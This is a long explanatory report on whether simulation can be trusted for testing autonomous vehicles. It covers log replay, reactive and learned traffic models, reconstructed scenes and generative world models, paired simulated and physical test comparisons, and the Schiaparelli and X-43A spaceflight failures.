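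Suppose a recording shows a car driving at a steady 20 m/s with another car 25 m behind it. If the tested car takes the first car's place and slows to 15 m/s, the replayed car behind it closes the gap at 5 m/s and hits it about five seconds later. A real driver would have slowed down, so the collision is a false alarm.

Replay can cause false passes too. Suppose the original driver turned left across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver braked to let them through. In the simulation, the tested car hesitates for a second before turning. The oncoming car still brakes, as it did in the recording, and the test passes. A real driver might have kept going after seeing the car hesitate.

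Li and colleagues measured the effect in AETHER, their simulator built from recorded drives. They ran four driving networks through 656 pairs of tests. One test in each pair used replayed traffic, and the other used cars that could brake for the tested car. With replayed traffic, 195 tests had a collision that was not the tested car's fault, compared with 9 when the other cars could brake. Nearly all of these collisions in replay were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking, so an ordinary difference in speed was usually enough to cause one.

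The number of tests in which the tested car was at fault for a collision rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues conclude that replay undercounts such collisions, but the increase is within the statistical uncertainty. If developers ignored rear-end collisions in replay, they would miss the real danger of a car that brakes for no reason.

### Traffic that follows rules

The Intelligent Driver Model is a common rule for making simulated drivers react. It calculates a driver's acceleration from the gap to the car ahead:

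acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s\* / s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The other values are the driver's maximum acceleration a, comfortable deceleration b, minimum gap s₀ and preferred time gap T. For example, suppose a driver is travelling at the desired speed of 20 m/s, 36 m behind a car doing 14 m/s. If a = 1 m/s², b = 2.25 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, the desired gap s\* is 2 + 30 + 40 = 72 m. This is twice the actual gap, so the driver brakes at 4 m/s².

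The planning benchmark nuPlan uses this model for its reactive cars. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the model reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run for longer. But its formula includes neither reaction time nor distraction. If the tested car brakes sharply from 20 m/s and the car behind can brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of 20 m for each second of reaction time. With a gap of 15 m, the simulated driver stops safely, but a person who takes one second to react would hit the tested car. Simulated traffic that reacts instantly can therefore hide the tested car's mistakes.

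Li and colleagues also replaced AETHER's traffic with a few cars that followed this formula. The outcome, collision or no collision, changed in 52% of runs for one driving network and 45% for another, compared with 5–6% when they repeated runs unchanged. The first network's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement changed the number of cars as well as their behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

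Pedestrians are harder to simulate. The nuPlan developers chose not to make them react, because they often behave uncooperatively. In AETHER, the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road depends on the gap in traffic, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a crossing and whether the approaching car yields. The researchers fitted most of these effects to recordings of pedestrians, but the recordings contained few yielding cars, so they had to assume the strength of that effect, which matters a great deal in tests where the car yields.

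### Learned traffic and its realism score

A learned traffic model is a neural network trained on recorded drives to predict how each road user will move next. The best-known measure of its realism comes from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour.

The model generates several continuations of a recorded scene, and the scoring program uses them to estimate how likely the model was to produce the recorded behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the program makes this estimate for nine properties in three groups: motion, such as speed and acceleration; interaction, such as the distance to other objects; and position on the road. The program combines the nine estimates into a score from 0 to 1, with extra weight on collisions.

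The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Simulated drivers that had learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but had a lower collision rate.

The challenge also has the traffic model control the tested car, so it cannot show how the model responds to a car that does something unexpected. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) controls the tested car separately from the traffic model. It uses 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from the recording in a way that other drivers have to respond to. Traffic replayed from the recordings collided with the tested car in 83% of them. The table shows how many times per scenario,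 on average, a simulated driver hit the tested car and was at fault.

| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded paths | Collisions when the model controls every car | Collisions when the tested car moves independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
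| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

The traffic model MTR strayed further from the recorded paths than CTG, another traffic model, but caused less than a quarter as many collisions with the car that neither model controlled. SMART's collisions increased elevenfold once it no longer controlled that car, partly because a model that controls every car can coordinate them. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these are not collision rates for ordinary traffic, but they mean that the traffic model may have caused a crash in such a simulator.

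A model that matches human driving on average may still misrepresent the moments before a crash. Suppose 999 drivers in 1,000 react to a hazard in one second and the last takes three. The average reaction time is 1.002 s. A model whose drivers all take one second is almost right on average, but it leaves out the one driver who would have crashed. Recorded drives contain few such drivers to learn from, and a score averaged over ordinary traffic barely changes if the model omits them.

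### Reconstructing streets from recordings

Developers can also turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and render what the sensors would register from a slightly different position. One form of neural rendering trains a network to give the colour and density at any point in the scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft-edged, translucent ellipsoids and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

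The program calculates a pixel's colour by following a line of sight and blending the ellipsoids it meets, from front to back. If the first has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first contributes 60% of the colour and the second contributes half of the remaining 40%, or 20%. The last 20% comes from whatever lies behind them.

The recorded images show the scene only from the original route. A group of ellipsoids that looks like a kerb from that route may not look like one from the next lane. The far side of a parked van may be missing because no camera recorded it.

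Li and colleagues compared several reconstruction methods on the recorded route and 3 m to the side of it. With one of them, PVG, a driving network's detection score fell from 0.232 on the route to 0.161 at the side. AETHER uses a second neural network to repair images from new positions. One driving network completed 42% of its route on average with these repairs and 10% without them.

AETHER also marks each moment of a test as trusted or untrusted, depending on how far the car has moved or turned away from the recorded route. With reactive traffic, only 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened at trusted moments. Poor images may have caused the other 36%.

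Simulation can agree well with reality on or near the recorded route. In *RealEngine* (2025), driving networks' scores with real and reconstructed sensor data differed by about 1%, but the networks' decisions did not affect what they saw next. *Cam2Sim* (2026) let the driving system's decisions affect what it saw, and compared a real drive with two simulations of it. Each simulation was run only three times. The system failed every run with a standard simulator's images and completed every run with images rendered by Gaussian splatting.

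### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that can produce views no camera recorded. It takes recent sensor data and the tested car's next movement and generates the sensor data that should follow. The driving software uses this output to choose the car's next movement, and the cycle repeats.

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of the scene (including traffic lights and other road users), and written instructions, such as to change the weather. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would register.

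Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. The company says the model stays realistic on new routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, but its announcement gave no accuracy figures. For many of these scenes, Waymo would have no real sensor data to compare the output with. If its cars have never scanned an elephant, the model extrapolates the lidar echo from videos and scans of other objects.

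Other developers have released similar systems. The British company Wayve says that early studies with its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving results, but *Autonomous Vehicle International*, which reported the claim, gives no measurements of the agreement. NVIDIA built OmniDreams to test driving software in real time. It generates only the sensor data, while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026). The conventional simulator therefore determines whether two cars have touched, even if the generated images are wrong.

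In log replay, recorded traffic does not react to the tested car, and some of the newest work addresses this old weakness. BirdDreams, from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, generates traffic that responds to the car, as Dobler reported in *BirdDreams* (2026). The Chinese company Qianli Technology released BehaviorWorldGen in September because cars in existing world simulators often fail to respond, according to 界面新闻's *千里科技发布BehaviorWorldGen框架，提升自动驾驶仿真交互能力* (2026).

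### Crashes that disappear

A model that generates only images has no separate record of where each object is and no solver that enforces the laws of motion. *PiL-World* (2026), a study of robot simulation, lists errors that make a generated test unreliable: objects appear, vanish, jump from place to place or move without being touched, and different camera views of the same scene don't match. An engineer may notice a car that dissolves but miss one that brakes slightly better than a real car could, because it looks normal.

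*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether such errors favour safe outcomes. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and gave two published models, Vista and GEM, the view half a second before impact and the path the car then took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Most often, the models made the car leave its given path, for example by stopping. Sometimes the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

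The researchers blame the training data. Recorded drives rarely contain crashes, because drivers resolve most conflicts in time, so the models have learned to generate safe outcomes for dangerous situations. A simulator with Vista's error rate would wrongly pass a car in 91 of 100 situations where it would really crash.

A third model, trained on crashes as well as ordinary driving, generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in four of 50 uneventful dashcam clips, while the other models each did so in one. The test crashes came from the same collection as its training videos, though from different recordings, so it may do less well on crashes from other sources. It did transfer to a small experiment with a research van and a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy had started to cross, decisions based on the third model favoured braking every time, while those based on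 Vista did so 30% of the time.

World models can also omit a recorded event when engineers use them to test what would have happened if the autonomous vehicle had acted differently. Suppose a recording shows a car pulling out of a side street, and an engineer wants to know whether braking earlier would have prevented a near miss. The usual method gives the model only the part of the recording from before the car appeared, along with the new braking action. If a car pulls out in 5% of the possible futures, 95% of the generated videos will leave it out, even though it pulled out in the recording.

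In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict what would have happened if a car had acted differently, using 186 cases. No real drive can show this, so they used the CARLA simulator to rerun the same simulated events with a different action. On a scale where 0 means that the event is missing and 1 that it matches the rerun, Vista and another model scored between 0.24 and 0.38. When the researchers added information from the rest of the recording, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. They did not test Waymo's model, but Waymo advertises it for the same kind of question, such as whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

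### Comparing generated tests with reality

The most prominent accuracy claim comes from Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks. In *Simulator realism* (2025), its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, reports a score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. Waabi recreates a real drive in simulation, runs the same software release in both, and compares the two paths. The score is 100 × (1 − average relative distance).

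Urtasun doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a truck that covers 300 m in ten seconds could be 0.9 m off on average. An error of that size hardly matters along the lane, but sideways it could determine whether the truck passes a parked car or hits it.

She also doesn't say how many drives the score covers. The five examples are all highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for merging traffic, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. An average can also hide a bad failure. If 99 drives scored 99.9% and one scored 80%, the average would be 99.7%.

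The result is good evidence that Waabi can simulate the kinds of drives it compared, and Urtasun's method is stricter than comparing averages. She calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, but the published examples include no crashes or near misses, where small differences in position matter most.

Researchers can compare more failures with robot arms, which can fail in real tests without doing much harm. They run several control programs on the same tasks in reality and in a world model, then calculate how closely the success rates correlate. A correlation of 1 means the results lie on a straight line. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six programs with 90 real runs each, but its world model replayed the commands from those runs, so errors in the generated images could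 not change the commands. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports 0.60 for one version of a model and 0.89 for another. All four groups tested simulators they had built themselves.

A simulator's success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If four programs really succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the simulator gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the simulator has halved every failure rate. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) erred in this direction, making tasks easier than they were in reality. In *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models showed failed grasps as successes. Their success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model. Both errors were measured against a physics simulator instead of real robots.

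A simulator can also rank control programs in the wrong order. Some models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked two programs the opposite way from real tests. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that this may happen when a new program reaches situations that earlier ones did not, or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A new release of driving software could do either.

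These experiments are useful for deciding which program is better, but a safety case needs much greater precision. With 20 real runs, as in *PlayWorld*, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Even a one-point error would be far too large for a car that must drive hundreds of millions of miles without a fatal crash.

### "Where's the ground truth?"

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, objects in principle to testing one AI system with another. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asks in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says developers do too little testing to know whether world models are good enough. She also says that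 using simulated data both to build and to validate them will lead to deaths.

The concern is greatest when the simulator and the driving software share errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company derives its driving software, simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving from one foundation model. If that model has learned that people never walk along a motorway at night, the simulator may not generate them, the driving software may not recognise them and the Critic may not detect the omission. Waymo does have a separate system in the car that checks each planned path. It is also unclear how far the World Model, which is based on Genie 3, shares the older foundation model's errors.

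Waymo responded to Axios by citing its safety record, which is strong evidence about the cars but much weaker evidence about the simulator, because Waymo also tests on closed courses and public roads. It also said that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but did not give Axios the figures. Elsewhere, Waymo accepts part of Koopman's point, saying that no amount of simulation can replace the experience of driving autonomously on real roads.

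Waabi cited its 99.7% score in reply, and Urtasun agreed that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it. Paired drives provide ground truth only for situations that a real truck has already encountered. Recorded crashes and staged tests with dummies provide it for some dangerous situations, but there is still none for the tornado and the elephant.

Waymo could also compare its simulator's predictions for each release with what the cars then did on the road. Its fleet would soon supply enough data to check the predictions about hard braking and minor collisions, but not those about fatal crashes.

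## Comparisons of simulated and physical test results

The most direct way to check a simulator's results is to repeat its tests on the physical machine. The false-alarm rate is the share of simulated failures that pass in the physical test. The false-pass rate is the share of simulated passes that fail in the physical test.

### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and physical tests of a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo software. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The researchers scanned a test site in Concord, California, and rebuilt it in the LGSVL simulator. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the stop lasted. A test failed if the centres of the car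 and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests failed.

The researchers chose seven of these tests to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failures, and two had passed comfortably. They ran each test two to five times.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
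|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Passed in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The false-alarm rate was 3 in 8, or 38%, and the false-pass rate was 1 in 15, or 7%. Both rates depend on the 2.5 m limit the researchers chose. In one of the five failures that recurred, the car was only 6 cm inside that limit.

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing the track tests. Seven tests picked at random from the 1,294 would have had only about a 13% chance of including a simulated failure. The chosen tests exposed what appear to be real faults in Apollo. In one run, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers blamed the other four unsafe runs on the planner, which tended to switch between yielding and overtaking. They diagnosed these faults from the track recordings,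 so the experiment does not show that the simulated car failed for the same reasons.

Simulation and track tests agreed better on whether a test was safe than on how the car and pedestrian moved. In one test, the car stayed at least 4.8 m from the pedestrian in simulation, but its smallest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They then measured the largest mismatch between paths, in metres of position or seconds of timing. This averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations, so the simulator's non-determinism explains only part of the gap. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate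 enough by itself to support guarantees about the real car.

### Why false passes are harder to count

Fremont and colleagues repeated more simulated passes than failures, which is unusual, because engineers rarely investigate passes.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated tests and 100 fail. Engineers repeat those 100 on a track and 60 fail again, so 40% of the simulated failures were false alarms. Nobody repeats the 9,900 passes. If 1% of them are false, the simulation missed 99 of the 159 tests that would fail on the track.

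| | Fails physically | Passes physically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Passes in simulation | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The engineers know only the first row. The simulator correctly predicts the outcome of 98.6% of tests but misses 99 of the 159 real failures (62%).

If 1% of simulated passes are false, a developer who repeats a hundred of them on a track has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the false-pass rate is no higher than 1%, the developer needs 299 physical passes in a row. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their track, then another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 299 runs with one pedestrian at one intersection would take about six full days of driving.

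The 15 track runs are compatible with a false-pass rate of up to about 28%, even if all 15 count as independent, and they were repeats of only five tests. The 7% is also hard to apply to the simulated passes that never reached the track. The one false pass came from a borderline test, which the researchers had chosen because a small error could turn it into a failure. The borderline tests produced one unsafe run out of ten, and the comfortable passes produced none out of five. False passes may be much rarer among comfortable passes, but five runs are too few to tell.

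### A small car on an indoor track

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) made many more comparisons by using a cheaper vehicle, the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car with a camera and its own simulator. The researchers ran it at up to 5 km/h around an 11 m track and built a copy of the track in the simulator. Three types of neural network steered the car in turn, and each completed 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track.

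The researchers then altered the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths each. With three types of network, this gave 285 pairs of one-lap tests. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, how early it did so and whether it recovered. The score was the same in 58% of pairs, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

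Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed physically (a false-pass rate of 29%). The published totals imply that about 18 of nearly 200 simulated failures did not recur in physical tests (a false-alarm rate of about 9%). In Fremont and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, false alarms were more common than false passes.

| | Full-size car | Small car |
|---|---|---|
| Physical runs that failed | 26% | 72% |
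| False-alarm rate | 38% | about 9% |
| False-pass rate | 7% | 29% |
| Physical failures that simulation missed | 17% | about 12% |

The small car's simulator was not necessarily more lenient. It missed a slightly smaller share of physical failures than the full-size car's simulator did, although the full-size car had only six. The main difference is that the image effects made most of the small car's physical runs fail. When failure is common, a simulated failure is usually right and a simulated pass is more often wrong. If milder effects had made only 5% of the physical runs fail, a simulator just as good at telling safe runs from unsafe ones would have had a false-pass rate below 1%. A developer therefore cannot apply a false-pass rate from one set of tests to another with a different mix of easy and hard cases.

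Whether simulation overstated the car's performance also depended on the type of effect. When the researchers changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the car passed 18 of 45 tests in simulation but only 7 of 45 physically. When they compressed, pixelated or distorted the images, it passed 30 in simulation and 35 physically. They also attacked the networks by adding a pattern to the images calculated to mislead the steering, and the car then passed 4 of 36 tests in simulation and 14 physically. No attack did more harm to the physical car than to the simulated one, so simulation was a conservative test for these attacks.

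The distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the car's position on the track did, so comparing only the networks' steering commands would have been misleading. The physical car followed a less smooth path, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this was because real images are noisier and the physical car takes time to respond to a command, a delay that was not simulated.

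The experiment does not completely isolate the simulator's errors. It used separately trained copies of each network for the simulator and the physical car, so some of the disagreement may come from the training. It also ran each test only once in each setting, so ordinary variation between runs counts as disagreement. Because software added the fog to the images in both settings, the results do not show how well simulated fog matches real fog.

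The researchers did find a way to look for false passes with fewer physical tests. During each simulated run, they repeatedly calculated the steering angle with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of the results to measure the network's uncertainty. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have taken 42 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 false passes. This method is good at finding false passes but would greatly overstate how common they are, because half of the selected tests failed physically, compared with 25 of all 86.

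### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than testing on a track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every test, a car drove along a straight road and one pedestrian crossed from the right. The researchers left out buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible.

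A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point to find dangerous situations. It produced 400 tests in each simulator. A test failed if the system did not detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. The researchers then ran each set of tests in the other simulator.

| Simulator that generated the tests | Failures that recurred in the other | Passes that became failures | Same verdict in both |
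|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) | 53% |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 | 94% |

The two simulators agreed on 94% of the Pro-SiVIC tests but only 53% of the other set. A developer who ran only the Pro-SiVIC tests would have concluded that the simulators were almost interchangeable. The results may differ because a search program finds whatever is dangerous in the simulator it uses, including situations that are dangerous only because of that simulator's peculiarities.

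Many test results changed between the simulators because the car and the pedestrian moved differently. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close but the system detected the pedestrian. In 59 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC tests rerun in PreScan, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian changed by 5 m or more, which is a large difference for a scene with one car, one pedestrian and a straight road.

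Engineers would also have drawn different conclusions about the system's weaknesses depending on which simulator they used. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. In both simulators, the system failed every generated test at 72 km/h or more. This was the only consistent finding, so it is the one most worth checking on a track.

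The Pro-SiVIC setup lost about a fifth of the messages between the simulator and the warning system. Borg and colleagues found that running each test 20 times in that setup and using the most common result removed the effect of the losses. They did no physical tests, so they could tell how often the simulators disagreed but not which one was right.

### What agreement between simulators shows

Few companies have a detailed model of their own vehicle, which can take up to five years to develop, so many test with general-purpose simulators. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) examined whether using two of these simulators works better than using one. They tested three lane-keeping networks on automatically generated roads, running every road in both the Udacity and BeamNG simulators. They then grouped similar tests and calculated a joint probability of failure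 for each group, reporting a failure only if the simulators agreed.

The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but those failures occurred in a third simulator, which modelled a 1:16-scale car. A similar model produced the 25 false passes in Stocco and colleagues' experiment. The combination's better predictions are a good reason to use a second simulator when no better model is available, but they do not show that the combination predicts failures in physical tests.

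Reporting only the failures that both simulators predict is also risky for a safety case. Suppose each simulator misses 20% of real failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe tests, and their errors are independent. Reporting only the shared failures would then reduce false alarms to 4% of safe tests but miss 36% of real failures.

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures missed | Safe tests with a false alarm |
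|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails the test | 20% | 20% |
| Both simulators fail the test | 36% | 4% |
| At least one of the two fails the test | 4% | 36% |

Requiring both simulators to agree on a failure saves engineers from investigating false alarms, but it nearly doubles the share of real failures they miss. For a safety case, it is better to treat a failure in either simulator as a failure until someone has explained it.

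The 4% in the last row holds only if the simulators' errors are independent, but simulators often share assumptions. Both might assume that the brakes respond instantly or that the road is dry. If such an assumption makes both simulators miss the same 10% of real failures, and their other errors are independent, the rule in that row misses 11% instead of 4%. Adding more simulators with the same assumption cannot reduce this below 10%.

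Researchers can introduce shared assumptions when they try to make a comparison fair. Borg and colleagues removed shadows from both simulators, so neither could reveal a failure caused by a shadow. Biagiola and colleagues gave their simulators the same two-lane road on a flat green plane, so their tests could not reveal failures caused by hills or parked cars.

A bad pass criterion can also produce agreement, even between a simulator and a real car. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed et al., 2024) describes a simulated car that ran a red light and still passed its test, because the oracle checked only whether it stayed in its lane. If a real car did the same on a track, the same oracle would pass it, and the two passes would count in the comparison as evidence that the simulator was accurate.

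Agreement between two separately developed simulators makes some errors less likely. If the braking car from the earlier example stops after 35 m in both, a bug in one program's solver or collision check is unlikely to explain the pass. But if both use the same estimate of 8 m/s² for the car's deceleration, their agreement is no evidence that the road provides that much grip. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise warn that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical results.

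Disagreement between simulators is often more useful than agreement. If two simulators consistently produce different pass/fail results for the same test, at least one is wrong, and engineers can use their limited track time to find out which.

### Why newer research provides few error rates

The experiments with the cars and the pedestrian detector date from 2020 and 2021. Simulators have improved since then, so the measured error rates may not apply to current ones. There are many newer studies, but few report whether simulated and physical tests had the same outcome.

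Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 (76%) aim to reduce the reality gap and 56 aim only to measure it. Researchers most often measure sensor data and the software's perception output (107 studies), followed by the car's path and speed (96). Collision rates appear in 26 studies, and rates of passing, failing or human intervention in only eight.

Of the 61 studies that combined several types of measurement, only three covered all four of the review's main types. Even a study that covers all four could find that simulated images are too bright and that the simulated car crashes less often than the physical one, without showing that the brightness prevents the crashes. To show that, researchers would have to correct only the brightness and see whether the test verdicts change.

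Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public collections of paired simulated and physical tests that report all four outcomes and separate routine cases from borderline ones. Other researchers can seldom work out the missing figures themselves, because 80% of the reviewed studies published no code, data or other test material.

The recent experiments with world models for robot arms have a related problem. They compared success rates in simulation and reality, but the rates can be equal even when individual tasks have different results. If an arm succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks in each setting, it may have succeeded at the same 60 tasks in both, or at only 20 tasks in both. In the second case, the success rates match although the simulator gave 40 false passes and 40 false alarms.

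In interviews that Song and colleagues published in 2026, practitioners who test automated driving said that evidence from simulation does not always transfer to the vehicle. They considered perception particularly hard to test in simulation because lighting, shadows and reflections are difficult to reproduce.

One interviewee explained that engineers often convert and compress a neural network to run on the car's computer, and that the converted network may behave differently from the original. If they test only the original in simulation, the results may not hold for the car, even if the simulator is perfect. Another interviewee described critical failures so rare that engineers struggle to reproduce them under identical conditions, which also makes it hard to check whether a simulator predicts them.

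The interviews do not measure how often any of this leads to a wrong verdict. Companies that run the same software in simulation and in large fleets are best placed to find out, but one interviewee said that developers rarely share comparable performance results or details of how they evaluate their systems.

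## Spaceflight failures in which simulation misled

Space agencies cannot rehearse a whole Mars landing on Earth, where the air is thicker and gravity is stronger, so they depend on simulation more than car developers do. When a landing fails, the spacecraft has usually radioed back data on its motion, so investigators can compare the simulated flight with the real one and trace the difference to a particular model or decision. Public agencies often publish the findings.

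### Schiaparelli's parachute

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. ESA's inspector general chaired the inquiry and published its findings in *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

Engineers could check the complete landing only in a simulator, which combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors, thrusters and guidance software. They ran it many times with randomly varied inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) and used the spread of the results to set the design margins.

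The parachute model left out a known effect of opening at supersonic speed, in which the parachute's open area grows and shrinks rapidly, making its pull on the lander vary. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. That was about Mach 2.05, within the range the engineers had predicted, so an unexpected speed does not explain what followed.

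1. Just after the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to signal that it had reached its limit.
2. While the flag was set, the guidance software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. It was really swinging back and forth. The error in the calculated angle grew to about 165°, which meant the lander was almost upside down.
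3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the calculated angle. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km became an altitude of −3.9 km.
4. The software detected that the radar and the other sensors disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. No check questioned the angle or rejected a negative altitude.
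5. The software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off. The lander fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

The engineers had believed that the flag lasted only 15 ms. If the sensor's limit were 150° per second, an error of about 2° would build up in 15 ms, but an error of 165° would take 1.1 s. Nobody measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor or tested how the sensor behaved at its limit after delivery.

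Tolker-Nielsen concludes that if the flag had lasted 15 ms, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and nobody would have discovered the other faults, including the faulty parachute model. A successful flight is therefore weak evidence that every model behind it was right.

With only the parachute model corrected, the simulator might not have predicted the crash either. The main contractor, rather than the sensor's manufacturer, had written the simulator's model of the sensor. If that model used the 15 ms figure, the simulated lander would have swung violently, recovered and landed.

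The project's other planned tests did not cover this behaviour either. A test bench with real electronics used a parachute model with the same omission, and engineers could not feed simulated motion into the bench's rotation sensor. The project cancelled a high-altitude drop test, which would have taken place below the speed of sound, where the parachute behaves more gently.

After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the parachute with its own, more detailed model, and the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs. A second simulator with a different parachute model could therefore have exposed the danger before launch. Some runs of ESA's simulator had already shown rotation faster than 150° per second, but nobody studied how much worse it could get.

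The inquiry board made 16 recommendations, several of them about simulation. It said engineers should verify every component model, have suppliers validate the models of their own equipment, and add worst-case combinations to the random runs. It also proposed a deliberately crude test, in which engineers apply an oscillating force of changing size and direction to the simulated lander and check that the guidance software still works. This test does not require engineers to predict the parachute's motion accurately, which the board considered very difficult.

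### The X-43A's missing safety margin

The X-43A was an uncrewed NASA research aircraft designed to fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Of these cases, it is the closest to a drone. On 2 June 2001, a B-52 bomber released it, mounted on a booster adapted from the Pegasus rocket. After 11.5 s the vehicle began to roll from side to side, further each time. The rudder's motor stalled at 13 s, and the fins broke off soon afterwards. Safety officers destroyed the vehicle 48.6 s after its release.

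Because of the B-52's weight limits, the booster flew lower than a Pegasus normally does. At the speed of sound, the pressure of the oncoming air was about 650 pounds per square foot, compared with 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. The designers relied on models of the booster, some inherited from Pegasus. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), these models understated how far the fin mechanism flexed, contained a mistake in the wind-tunnel data, and left out how the heat protection had changed the vehicle's shape.

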